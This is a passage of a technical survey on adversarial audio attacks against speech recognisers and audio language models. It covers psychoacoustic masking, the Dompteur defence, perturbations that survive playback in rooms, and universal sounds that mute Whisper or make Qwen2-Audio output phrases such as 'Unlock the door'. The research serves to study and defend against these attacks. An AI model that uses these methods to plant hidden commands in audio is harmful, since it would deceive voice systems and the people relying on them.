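Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers tried to tell altered recordings from the originals and were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant in a test that allowed for variation between people and recordings. Schwarzer and colleagues accept that a less cautious test might have found a significant difference. With only 12 pairs of recordings, a small audible difference could easily go undetected.

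On one recording and one model, plain limits produced more audible noise than limits based on masking when the limits were adjusted so that the attacks did similar damage. Without masking over time, the thresholds had to be loosened by 3.6 dB to get the same effect.

Forcing a chosen output was much harder. The models' output resembled the target speech by an automatic measure of intelligibility, but people could hear "at most a faint robotic hint" of it. The measure may have overstated the resemblance, since the attack was designed to raise it. Still, the result resembles the gap between untargeted and targeted errors in speech recognition.

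### Removing the sounds that people can't hear

Designers can test how much inaudible sound matters by removing it from the recogniser's input. Schönherr and colleagues predicted in 2018 that training on MP3-compressed speech would only move the weakness into the audible part of the signal. Eisenhofer and colleagues later built Dompteur, a version of Kaldi that filters out sounds people can't hear.

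Dompteur calculates the hearing threshold for each cell and deletes any cell whose level is no higher than the threshold plus a margin Φ. It also discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained the recogniser from scratch on speech filtered this way. At a margin of 0 dB, the filter removes only sounds that should be inaudible, but at higher margins it also removes sounds that people can hear.

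Some inaudible perturbations pass through the filter because it keeps or deletes whole cells. If the speech in a cell is loud enough to keep, any perturbation in that cell is kept too. In the earlier example, noise at 65 dB and 1,000 Hz would be inaudible under the 80 dB tone but would pass through the filter with it. Dompteur deletes the cells where the speech itself is inaudible, which are the cells where a hidden perturbation can change the features most.

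Ordinary Kaldi evidently uses some of this hidden sound, because its word error rate on normal speech rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered the recordings. Some of that rise may have occurred because the model wasn't trained on filtered speech. But Dompteur, which was trained on filtered speech, did almost as well on unfiltered speech, with an error rate of 6.33% compared with 6.10%.

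The researchers then attacked Dompteur with full knowledge of the filter. They calculated gradients through it, set no limit on loudness and tried to make Dompteur transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". For each recording, they tried four step sizes, with up to 2,000 steps for each, and kept the quietest successful attempt. The table gives the segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is negative when the noise is stronger than the speech.

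| Recogniser and attack | Word error rate without an attack | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no masking limit | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, with masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 3 dB | 6.13% | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
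| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | none |

The row for a margin of 0 dB is the most relevant to geometry because the filter removes only inaudible cells at that margin. The attack still succeeded on every recording, and it needed only 2.4 dB more noise than the attack on Kaldi without a masking limit. Success fell sharply only when the filter also removed audible sound, which is also when most of the loss in accuracy appeared. At a margin of 14 dB, Dompteur made about a third more errors on ordinary speech than Kaldi did.

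The linear formula gives a rough estimate of how many directions depended on inaudible sound. For a fixed permitted size, the number of perpendicular directions is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest successful amplitude. Raising that amplitude by 2.4 dB would remove about 43% of the directions. At a margin of 6 dB, the increase is 10.5 dB, which would remove about 91%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the loss for a chosen sentence is far from linear and the search did not aim for the quietest perturbation. They suggest that inaudible sound accounted for a sizeable share of the directions, but that many others remained in audible sound.

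Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, reporting that Dompteur forced attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, or about 16 times the amplitude. This figure comes from comparing the masked attack on Kaldi with the attack on Dompteur at a margin of 12 dB, where only two attempts succeeded. The same comparison at a margin of 0 dB gives 5.4 dB.

The lack of successes at a margin of 14 dB is limited evidence that no adversarial directions remain. There were only 50 attempts, all with the same target sentence, and zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The search method may also have contributed to the failures. A deleted cell has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero, and the search has no signal to make the cell louder even when that would bring it back into use. This affects more cells as the margin grows. Even at 0 dB,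 the results depended heavily on step size, with the smallest steps succeeding on 31 recordings and the largest on 49. A search that could restore deleted cells might succeed at higher margins.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested removing directions by frequency alone, switching off the hearing filter and training models that used only part of the frequency range. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 recordings when the model used 300 to 7,000 Hz, and on 11 when it used 300 to 3,000 Hz, which corresponds to about 27,000 of the 80,000 dimensions in the running example. The successful perturbations were almost equally strong, with average ratios of 7.8 and 7.3 dB. When the model ignored most frequencies, the attack put more of its noise into the remaining ones.

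To check that the noise was audible, Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 people to rate clean recordings, attacks on Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur. The ratings differed strongly, and the researchers conclude that Dompteur makes attacks easy to notice. Their main statistical test doesn't isolate that effect, because it also included the clean recording and a deliberately degraded one, and those two alone would produce a large difference. For speech, the test used two sets of recordings, each of which had to include a successful attack at a margin of 12 dB. The main experiment had produced only two such attacks.

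Even loud noise does not make the attacker's sentence audible. Eisenhofer and colleagues see the eventual goal as a recogniser that produces "send secret financial report" only when a listener would hear those words too.

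## Whether loudspeakers, rooms and microphones remove the adversarial directions

The attacks on Kaldi and Dompteur fed sound files directly to the recogniser. When an attacker plays a recording aloud instead, the loudspeaker, room and microphone change the samples before they reach the recogniser. Perturbations that are not designed to survive these changes tend to fail. Qin and colleagues passed their own masked perturbations and those of Carlini and Wagner through simulated rooms, and neither kind ever produced the target sentence.

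### What playback does to a perturbation

Loudspeakers and microphones handle some frequencies better than others. Rooms also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, because sound reaches the microphone by several paths. Suppose an echo as strong as the direct sound travels 17 centimetres further and arrives half a millisecond later. At 1,000 Hz, its peaks coincide with the troughs of the direct sound, and the two cancel. At 2,000 Hz, the peaks coincide and the amplitude doubles. Moving the microphone slightly changes which frequencies cancel.

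These distortions were the main obstacle for *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020), an attack designed to survive playback. Chen and colleagues attributed most of the damage to the devices and the path between them, which both alter some frequencies more than others.

Playback also adds background noise and shifts the timing. A recogniser divides sound into frames from the moment the recording starts, so a perturbation computed for one alignment with the frames may be recorded at a different one. If a model starts a frame every 160 samples, there are 160 possible alignments.

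A single filter describes all of these effects except the noise, as long as the sound doesn't overload the equipment. The microphone receives

z(n) = Σ h(m) × [x(n − m) + δ(n − m)] + w(n),

where the sum runs over m, w is the noise, and h is the room impulse response, the sound that the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. At 16,000 samples a second, half a second of echoes takes 8,000 values of h.

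### One perturbation for many rooms

For each room, some region of input space contains the perturbations that produce the target sentence there. A perturbation that works in every likely room must lie in the overlap of all these regions. Researchers look for the overlap by minimising the average loss over rooms:

minimise E_h [ L(f(h ∗ (x + δ) + w), t) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here h ∗ means "filtered by room h", and E_h is the average over the rooms the attacker expects. The idea comes from research on images. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) cites a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle. More recently, *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) averaged over 615 measured room responses to create perturbations meant to protect private speech from commercial recognisers. A low average loss does not guarantee success in every room, so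 some researchers also check the transcript in a set of rooms before they stop the search.

The linear formula shows how much larger a perturbation might have to be to work in many rooms at once. Suppose the loss for the target must fall by γ in each of M rooms, and each room has a gradient of length G. For one room, the smallest successful perturbation has length γ/G. If the gradients for different rooms are perpendicular, a step along one room's gradient does not lower the loss in the others. The perturbation must then contain a full step for every room, and by Pythagoras's theorem its length is √M × γ/G. That is 10 × log₁₀M dB more than for one room, or 28 dB for 700 rooms. If all the gradients coincide, a perturbation of length γ/G is enough for every room.

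Real rooms should fall somewhere in between. A room's gradient is weak at the frequencies the room cancels, so rooms with different echoes have different gradients, but they all come from the same speech and recogniser. If the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is ρ, the amplitude must rise by a factor of √(M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)).

| Cosine between the gradients of any two rooms | Extra amplitude for 10 rooms | Extra amplitude for 700 rooms |
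|---|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | 10 dB | 28 dB |
| 0.01 | 9.6 dB | 19.4 dB |
| 0.1 | 7.2 dB | 9.9 dB |
| 0.5 | 2.6 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 1 (identical) | 0 dB | 0 dB |

Even slight similarity between rooms limits how much larger a perturbation must be to work in all of them, since the factor can never exceed 1/√ρ, however many rooms there are. The measured increase therefore indicates how far rooms share adversarial directions, and it also limits the number of directions that work in every room. At a fixed permitted size, an increase of 10 dB leaves at most a tenth of the perpendicular directions that the linear formula gives for a single room.

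### From half a metre to six metres

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, misled DeepSpeech with sound played aloud. They altered two four-second clips of music, a Bach cello suite and a pop song, so that the model would transcribe them as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". Their search averaged over 615 measured room responses, added random noise and kept the perturbation within a middle band of frequencies. They played the altered clips through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, and over FM radio in the same room. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a perturbation that worked in all ten playbacks by loudspeaker and all ten by radio.

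These perturbations were strong, with signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) ranging from 13.4 dB, where the perturbation had about a fifth of the music's amplitude, down to 0.2 dB, where the two were almost equal. The perfect scores also partly reflect selection. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 versions from successive stages of the search, ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. They then reported the quietest version that always worked. Because both originals were music, the experiment provides little evidence about the inputs around ordinary speech.

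In another of their tests, the search left out the room responses. It still found a working "hello world", but the perturbation had to be 13.5 dB stronger for the Bach and 15.6 dB stronger for the pop song. A perturbation that relies on resistance to random noise must tolerate disturbances in every direction, whereas rooms change a sound only in certain ways. The weaker perturbations found with room responses suggest that the regions for different rooms overlap much closer to the original than resistance to random noise would require.

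In 2019, Qin and colleagues tested attacks on full sentences of speech, but only in simulated rooms. They computed perturbations using 1,000 rooms and tested them in 100 others. The Lingvo speech recognizer transcribed the exact target in 63% to 65% of tests, but it transcribed only 31% of the unaltered recordings without mistakes in the same rooms. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial examples did not fully work when played aloud.

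Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, also computed perturbations for simulated rooms, but they played them to DeepSpeech in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb echoes. Their test therefore covered the loudspeaker and microphone but not the room. When one loudspeaker played both the speech and the perturbation at moderate volume, they report average word error rates of 3.0 and 4.0 for two decoders. These figures can't be percentages, because one wrong word in a target as short as "open the door" would give a rate of 33%. Whether they are ratios or counts of wrong words, the output was far from the target.

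The attack worked better when one loudspeaker played the speech and another, ten centimetres away, played the perturbation. In this setup, with the microphone 15 centimetres from the loudspeakers, the decoder with a language model produced the exact target in three of four trials.

Metamorph has the best published results for distance. Chen and colleagues report 90% success against DeepSpeech at 6 metres with nothing between the loudspeaker and the microphone, and 90% at 3 metres for a version that sounds better.

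Schönherr and colleagues tested their attack, Imperio, in more varied surroundings. They simulated rooms between 2 and 15 metres long and wide, then played altered speech to Kaldi in four real rooms that the search had not used. They prepared 20 examples for each test, discarded any that were too loud to play without distortion, and played each of the rest five times. Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, and the error rate measures how much Kaldi's transcription differs from the target.

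| Room | Reverberation time | Loudspeaker in view: exact successes | Error rate | Loudspeaker hidden: exact successes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, driest setting | 0.42 s | 2 of 20 | 33% | – | – |
| Laboratory, most echoing setting | 0.65 s | 2 of 20 | 69% | – | – |
| Lecture room | 0.80 s | 2 of 20 | 40% | 0 of 20 | 71% |
| Meeting room | 0.74 s | 1 of 20 | 55% | 0 of 20 | 62% |
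| Office | 0.64 s | 1 of 20 | 74% | 1 of 20 | 83% |

In the last test, the loudspeaker stood outside the office with the door open. Few examples produced the whole target, but Kaldi often transcribed much of it, so the perturbations kept part of their effect in rooms they were not made for. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute many examples and needs only one that works.

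The perturbations in the table came from simulations with about half a second of echoes and had an average segmental SNR of 3.2 dB. Simulating only the first 512 samples of each room response allowed quieter perturbations, at 7.6 dB, but these worked in 5 of 20 cases in the least echoing laboratory setting and in none in the most echoing one. Covering the longer echoes therefore required perturbations about 4.4 dB louder relative to the speech.

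Schönherr and colleagues also compared perturbations made for rooms in general with ones made for rooms resembling the laboratory. For speech, the general ones had the lower error rate (42% against 65%), and the researchers conclude that an attacker is better off without knowledge of the room. The results don't support such a strong conclusion, since each kind had six exact successes in 60 attempts across speech, music and birdsong. But if different rooms had unrelated gradients, perturbations made for a wider range of rooms should have performed visibly worse, and they did not.

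### The measured price

Ettenhofer and colleagues provide the clearest estimate of how much simulated rooms lower an attack's SNR, because they attacked the same 50 speech recordings with and without them. Their search drew new rooms at every step and also added noise and random delays. On average, the SNR fell by 7.1 dB, from 22.7 to 15.6 dB.

That average leaves out the failures, which were more common with rooms. The search found a perturbation in 71.5% of cases with rooms and 94.5% without them. The shortest target, "Please open the door", avoids most of this problem because the search succeeded at least 98% of the time either way. For that target, the perturbation was 9.6 dB larger with rooms, or about three times the amplitude. Under the linear assumption, nine rooms with perpendicular gradients would require the same increase, as would an unlimited number of rooms whose gradients have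 a pairwise cosine of about 0.11. At a fixed permitted size, about a ninth of the perpendicular adversarial directions could remain.

The estimate is rough, because the loss for a chosen sentence is far from linear and the added noise and delays account for part of the extra distortion. That extra distortion is still far less than hundreds of unrelated rooms would require. By comparison, Qin and colleagues cite research in which physical attacks on image classifiers needed more than 16 times (24 dB) the distortion of digital ones.

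Shared directions roughly predict how a perturbation's success in new rooms depends on the number of room responses used to make it. When Ettenhofer and colleagues used a fixed set of 32 room responses, the perturbations for "Please open the door" worked in only 14% to 18% of new simulations. The rate was 46% to 48% with 128 responses and 86% with new responses at every step. The smallest perturbation that works for 32 rooms only just succeeds in those rooms. If the cosine is 0.11, it achieves about 80% of the required change in a new room and fails. At the same cosine, the smallest perturbation for 128 rooms achieves 94%, so a small increase in amplitude would make it succeed.

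It made almost no difference whether the fixed set came from many rooms or from many positions in a single room. The positions of the loudspeaker and microphone may matter more than the room, as the example of the 17-centimetre echo suggests.

The perturbations that Ettenhofer and colleagues tested succeeded in simulation, but none produced the exact target in a small real office with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. The error rate was about 95%, rising to 99% at 3 metres. When they restricted the simulated reverberation times to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, the range that best suited the office, 8.4% of playbacks of the shortest target succeeded, and two of the 50 recordings worked every time. Narrowing the range therefore helped, which is the reverse of what Schönherr and colleagues found for speech, though the recognisers, rooms and equipment all differed.

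### More than 700 simulated rooms

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, required success in every simulated room, which directly tests whether the rooms' adversarial regions overlap. He generated more than 700 variants of one room by moving the walls, the loudspeaker and the microphone, then searched for a single perturbation that made wav2vec 2.0 write the exact target in all of them. The search succeeded in about an hour, so the more than 700 regions share at least one point. The paper gives no SNR, so we cannot compare that point's distance with the 28 dB that perpendicular gradients would imply.

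When he played this perturbation through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop, none of the ten playbacks produced the exact target. He then continued the search while gradually increasing a penalty on noise above the masking threshold, and the resulting perturbation succeeded in four of ten playbacks. Leaving out parts of the simulation gave worse results.

| Effects included in the simulation | Exact successes | Error rate against the target |
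|---|---|---|
| Devices, room and timing | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| Room and timing | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Devices and room | 1 of 10 | 24% |
| Devices and timing | 0 of 10 | 87% |

Ten playbacks of one sound are too few to tell the first three rows apart, but the last row is clearly different. Echoes did far more damage than the devices or the timing did.

Protopopov did not expect the masking penalty to improve the attack. It probably did so because the search ran longer, for 11.5 hours instead of 1. The first search stopped as soon as it found a perturbation that worked in every simulated room. That perturbation was probably at the edge of the overlap, the set of perturbations that work in all those rooms, so a small difference between the simulation and the real room would make it fail. Each increase in the penalty forced the search to find the overlap again, and may have left the perturbation further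 inside it.

### Surviving the room without being heard

Four of the studies allow a comparison between room-resistant perturbations with and without a masking limit.

| Study | Test | Exact successes without masking | With masking | Audibility with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Simulated rooms | 63–65% | 50% | 83% heard noise (6% for clean speech) |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Played aloud, laboratory | 12 of 60 | 2 of 60 | No listening test reported |
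| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Played aloud, office | None | None | 6% of answers were "clean" (82% for the originals) |
| Protopopov | Played aloud | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Still audible as noise |

Qin and colleagues used masking to make their room-resistant examples less noticeable, but only 81% of the examples kept any resistance. The noise in these was still easy to hear, since listeners who compared one with the original picked out the original 89% of the time, compared with 97% before masking.

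In Schönherr and colleagues' tests, the hearing thresholds reduced the noise by 2 to 4 dB but removed most of the exact successes. They removed the fewest with the longest simulated echoes, where two of 20 examples worked both with and without the thresholds, although the error rate rose from 33% to 70%.

In simulations by Ettenhofer and colleagues, masking lowered the error rate from 37% to 26% while the noise grew by 12 dB. Loud sounds presumably hid much of the noise, but some must have been audible, because listeners who compared these recordings with the originals never judged them identical.

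Yakura and Sakuma did not use a masking limit, but they tested listeners. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal in the altered music, and nobody heard the hidden phrase. They give no figure for the unaltered clips, so some of those listeners may have been describing the music itself. Szurley and Kolter used an automatic score of speech quality, which masking raised from 3.3 to 4.0 out of 4.5. They calculated it for the digital files, not the sound in the chamber.

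Chen and colleagues describe Metamorph's perturbations as imperceptible. On their measure of distortion, where lower is better, the 3-metre version scores 21.1 and the 6-metre version 25.2. These scores rank attacks but don't show whether people notice them. When Qin and colleagues tested audio files, almost as many listeners heard noise in clean speech as in altered speech. By that standard, none of these listening tests shows that an attack can produce a chosen sentence after playback in a room without people noticing the alteration.

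### How far the results extend

Sceptics can argue that the attacks succeeded only because of the particular rooms, devices and phrases used. Their best evidence is the contrast between 86% success in simulation and none in a real office. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation was incomplete because it left out the characteristics of the loudspeaker and microphone. Yakura and Sakuma, Ettenhofer and colleagues, and Protopopov each used one model of loudspeaker and one main microphone, so their results don't show whether a perturbation would work with different equipment. Szurley and Kolter add that home assistants use several microphones and clean up the sound before recognising it, which would probably weaken their attack severely.

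Longer target sentences are also harder to produce. In simulated rooms, the error rate was 12% for "Please open the door" and between 23% and 60% for three sentences of eight or nine words. A perturbation for a longer sentence has to withstand the room's distortion at more moments, so the set of perturbations that work in several rooms should shrink with each added word.

The adversarial directions may exist despite these failures. A perturbation fitted to the wrong set of rooms can fail even if an equally loud one would work better. Two of Ettenhofer and colleagues' recordings went from never working to always working after only the simulated reverberation time changed. The sceptics' case is stronger as a claim about what attackers can do today than about the geometry of the input space.

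That case also concerns attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence. Liao and colleagues used the same procedure as in their digital tests and made no allowance for the room, yet their altered speech gave Whisper a word error rate of 78% after playback. They tested only one indoor setting, but the result suggests that errors of any kind survive playback much more easily than a particular sentence does.

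## Whether one perturbation misleads a model on many recordings

Nearly all the attacks described so far computed a new perturbation for each recording. An attacker can instead look for a universal perturbation, a single signal that misleads a model on many recordings, including ones not used to compute it. A universal perturbation can exist only if most recordings have a decision boundary nearby in the same direction, which separate perturbations do not require.

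### What a shared direction implies

The linear calculation for many rooms also applies to many recordings, where ρ is now the cosine of the angle between the gradients of any two recordings. A universal perturbation needs at most 1/√ρ times the smallest amplitude that works on one recording. A perturbation made for one recording and reused on another needs 1/ρ times that amplitude, because it achieves only a fraction ρ of the change needed on the other recording. If ρ is 0.01, the universal perturbation needs 10 times the amplitude (20 dB) and the reused one needs 100 times (40 dB).

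A moderate amount of speech is enough to find the shared direction. At the same cosine, the smallest perturbation that works on 1,000 recordings achieves 91% of the change needed on a new recording, and the smallest that works on 5,000 achieves 98%.

A universal perturbation shows that different recordings share an adversarial direction, which may mean that the same weakness in the model affects them all. It does not increase the number of adversarial directions around any one recording.

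### Errors of any kind

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, adapted a method from image research to DeepSpeech. They started with a silent perturbation and went through 5,000 recordings from Common Voice one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the transcript by more than half its length, they took gradient steps to find a small addition that did. They then added it to the perturbation and clipped any samples that exceeded the size limit. The finished perturbation lasted about nine seconds, and they trimmed it or padded it with silence to fit each new recording.

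| Largest change to any sample, in 16-bit units | Average peak relative to the speech | Success on training recordings | Success on unseen recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 90.6% | 88.2% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on unseen recordings as on the training set, and random noise with the same limit did far less damage. Neekhara and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations exploit "geometric correlations in the decision boundaries". The success on unseen recordings is much better evidence for this than the comparison with noise, because the perturbations were not fitted to those recordings. The comparison would not establish it alone, since a perturbation made for a single recording also does more damage than noise.

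This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial inputs lie in narrow pockets, at least when any serious transcription error counts as misleading the model. A signal that doesn't depend on the words in a recording would rarely land in a small pocket specific to that recording.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) later compared universal and tailored perturbations at the same loudness. It attacked wav2vec 2.0 with three-second perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB. The main attack works on live speech. It captures the first few seconds, and a language model forecasts the next words from the transcript so far. A separate network then turns the sound, the transcript and the forecast into a perturbation for the speech to come. The table gives simple averages over the twelve combinations of listening time and delay tested.

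| What the attacker used | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.3% |
| Sound so far | 15.6% |
| Sound, transcript and forecast of the next words | 21.4% |
| The same, with wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the next words as the forecast | 17.4% |
| The whole recording, with projected gradient descent (PGD) | 13.5% |

White noise of the same strength changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 points. The universal perturbation did about as much damage as PGD, which could tailor its perturbation to the whole recording. Tailoring may still help, because PGD evidently missed better perturbations. An attacker with the whole recording could reuse the universal perturbation, so the best tailored perturbation must do at least as much damage. PGD did less in three of the twelve settings.

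All of these attacks aimed for errors of any kind, so the experiment does not show which phrases an attacker can force a model to write. The forecasts also did not have to be right. In nine of the twelve settings, the language model's forecast led to more errors than wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the coming words. Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage to having text as an input at all, not to predicting the right words.

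### Which phrases one perturbation can produce

In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) looked for single perturbations that would make a model write the same chosen text for any recording. They compared three models with the same type of encoder. The attention model writes text piece by piece and selects which part of the sound to use for each piece. The transducer also uses the text so far, but it moves through the sound in order. The third model uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

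They computed four-second perturbations on a training set of about 281,000 audiobook recordings. They either mixed the perturbation into the start of the speech or played it beforehand, and tested it on 2,620 other recordings. The figures in brackets are the perturbation's peak relative to the speech's peak.

| Target and position | Attention model | Transducer | CTC model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript, added to the speech | 99.4% (−7.7 dB) | 14.7% (6.0 dB) | 3.3% (6.0 dB) |
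| Empty transcript, before the speech | 99.5% (−30.9 dB) | 41.2% (−3.5 dB) | 1.3% (−4.7 dB) |
| "thank you", added to the speech | 98.7% (−0.6 dB) | 1.9% (6.0 dB) | 0% (6.0 dB) |
| "thank you", before the speech | 99.9% (−23.5 dB) | 35.7% (−0.2 dB) | 0% (−0.3 dB) |

Lu and colleagues did not try to hide the perturbations, and at 6 dB a perturbation's peak is twice that of the speech. The perturbations that succeeded when added to the speech were loud, so they provide little evidence about boundaries close to a recording.

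The differences between the models partly reflect how each handles the unaltered speech after the perturbation ends. The attention model attended to the first few seconds, output the target text and stopped. The CTC model has to assign a symbol to every frame, so the remaining speech still produced letters. The success rate of added perturbations against the transducer fell sharply for recordings longer than four seconds.

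When Lu and colleagues counted any error as a success, the order of the models reversed. A universal perturbation raised the word error rate to 76% on the attention model, 88% on the transducer and 106% on the CTC model. They don't report how loud these perturbations were.

Success also depended on the phrase. These results are for the attention model, with the perturbation before the speech:

| Target | Success | Peak relative to the speech |
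|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 99.8% | −23.6 dB |
| "carpe diem" | 95.7% | −11.3 dB |
| "to be or not to be" | 66.9% | −18.1 dB |
| "to be or not to be that is the question" | 1.6% | not reported |
| A 26-word sentence about Sisyphus | 0% | not reported |

Short phrases made of common words were the easiest to force with a single perturbation. Carlini and Wagner could force almost any sentence of ordinary length by computing a new perturbation for each recording. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that the directions leading to a long chosen sentence are mostly specific to each recording. Lu and colleagues note that their perturbations contained sounds similar to the target phrase, so the model may partly have been recognising a distorted version of it.

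They also computed five perturbations that each made the attention model return an empty transcript for one recording. On the unseen recordings, these worked only 0.7% of the time on average. This low rate does not rule out a shared direction, because in the linear calculation, reusing a perturbation made for one recording takes far more amplitude than using a universal one. The attention model had also been easy to silence with a single signal added to all recordings.

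### An attack on the encoder alone

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used a universal perturbation to produce longer phrases. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, which passes the output of a Whisper encoder to a language model. For each target phrase, they synthesised a recording and saved the encoder's output for it. Then, without using the language model, they searched for one perturbation that would make each frame of the encoder's output, whatever the speech, point in the same direction as the corresponding frame of the saved output.

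They computed the perturbations on audiobook recordings and tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets, which contained new speakers. A test counted as a success only if the model produced the exact phrase, although they accepted spellings such as "quinn" for "Qwen".

| Target | Telephone-style speech in three English accents | Audiobooks | One-second spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|
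| "Hey Qwen" | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| Random noise, any target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The noise baseline used five random signals with the same limit on each sample. It shows that not just any disturbance of this size triggers the phrases, but random noise was never likely to produce a chosen target.

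The perturbations were not especially quiet, with a limit of 2% of full scale, or about 655 units in 16-bit audio. In the running example, where a typical speech sample has a size of 2,000, a perturbation that stayed at this limit would have an SNR of about 10 dB. Ziv and colleagues show that the spectrum of the speech looks almost unchanged, but they report no listening test.

The 93.6% for "I will delete your data" is surprising because one second is barely long enough to say the sentence. The result would make sense if the perturbation continued into the silence that Whisper's encoder adds to fill its 30-second input, because part of the perturbation would then act as a separate sound rather than as a change to the speech.

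Neither Carlini and Wagner nor Qin and colleagues measured an adversarial region, although Ziv and colleagues write that the two groups' earlier attacks prove the existence of "dense adversarial regions in input space". The universal perturbations are better evidence that the regions around different recordings overlap, but three targets are too few to indicate how many directions the recordings share.

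### Short sounds that silence or redirect a model

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues computed a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper return an empty transcript when played before the speech. Whisper stops writing when it outputs a special end-of-transcript token, so they searched for a sound that makes this token the most likely first output. They computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, using 2,864 audiobook recordings for training and the same limit of 2% of full scale. Each sound muted 97.8% to 99.7% of 2,939 unseen audiobook recordings, and at least 92% of recordings in three other collections. Random sounds had no effect.

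In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used the same approach to change Whisper's task. They set the medium-sized model to transcribe French and searched for a sound that would make it translate into English. A sound with the same length and limit as in the muting attack produced English for about 43% of recordings. A sound lasting 5.12 seconds raised this to 98%, but its limit was twice the largest value an ordinary sound file can hold, so loudness was effectively unrestricted.

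For almost every recording, Whisper wrote either entirely in English or entirely in French. When the long sound made it translate French recordings into English, the translations were about as good as Whisper's normal ones. German, Russian and Korean recordings also came out in English at least 95% of the time, though the translations were worse than usual.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the muting attack to Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, two models that combine a speech encoder with a large language model. A 0.64-second sound muted almost no recordings on either model, but a 3.2-second sound muted at least 99.9% of recordings on Qwen2-Audio. On Granite-Speech, the longer sound muted 98.5% with greedy decoding and 46.0% with beam search set to favour longer transcripts.

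Granite-Speech 3.2, from 2025, is the newest model in these experiments, so it is uncertain how well the results hold for models released in 2026. Work on the attacks continues. *DUAP* (2026) describes universal perturbations that disrupt speech recognition and speaker recognition at the same time, and *GhostPrefix* (2026) concerns universal sounds played before speech.

### A nearby boundary or a control signal

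A sound played before the speech leaves the speech itself unchanged. It may work by triggering something the model learned as a command, such as "stop writing" or "translate", rather than by exploiting boundaries close to each recording.

Geometrically, the two explanations are compatible. If we put 0.64 seconds of silence before the original recording, the muting sound becomes an ordinary perturbation of 10,240 samples. In the five-second example, its SNR would be about 19 dB or more. The altered recording is therefore fairly close to one that Whisper transcribes normally, and a decision boundary lies between them. But that boundary may only separate writing something from writing nothing, and we may learn nothing from it about the boundaries between different sentences.

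Several results support the control-signal explanation for muting. One wrong token is enough to make Whisper return an empty transcript, whereas a CTC model has no end token and must output a blank at every frame to do the same. Lu and colleagues silenced their attention model almost every time but their CTC model hardly ever. The beam-search result on Granite-Speech also shows that the effect depends heavily on the decoder's stopping rule.

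When the muting sound did not completely silence the medium-sized Whisper model, the new transcript differed from the normal one by 51%, with missing words accounting for 44 of those points. The remaining words were mostly the same. If the sound had pushed the speech across boundaries between words, many more of them should have been wrong. The good French translations also suggest that it did not, since Whisper still captured the meaning of the speech.

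However, Raina, Ma and colleagues found that a sound computed to mute one Whisper model did not mute another. They conclude that the token that ends a transcript has no real sound for Whisper to learn in training, and that the search finds a different substitute for each model.

The sound's effect can also depend on the speech it is added to, so it does not always act as a fixed "stop" command. Ma, Qian and colleagues trained one sound to silence Qwen2-Audio only when the speech was Chinese. It muted 92.6% of Chinese recordings and none of the English ones, although errors on the English speech rose. Another sound muted 92.2% of recordings of women and 14.7% of recordings of men.

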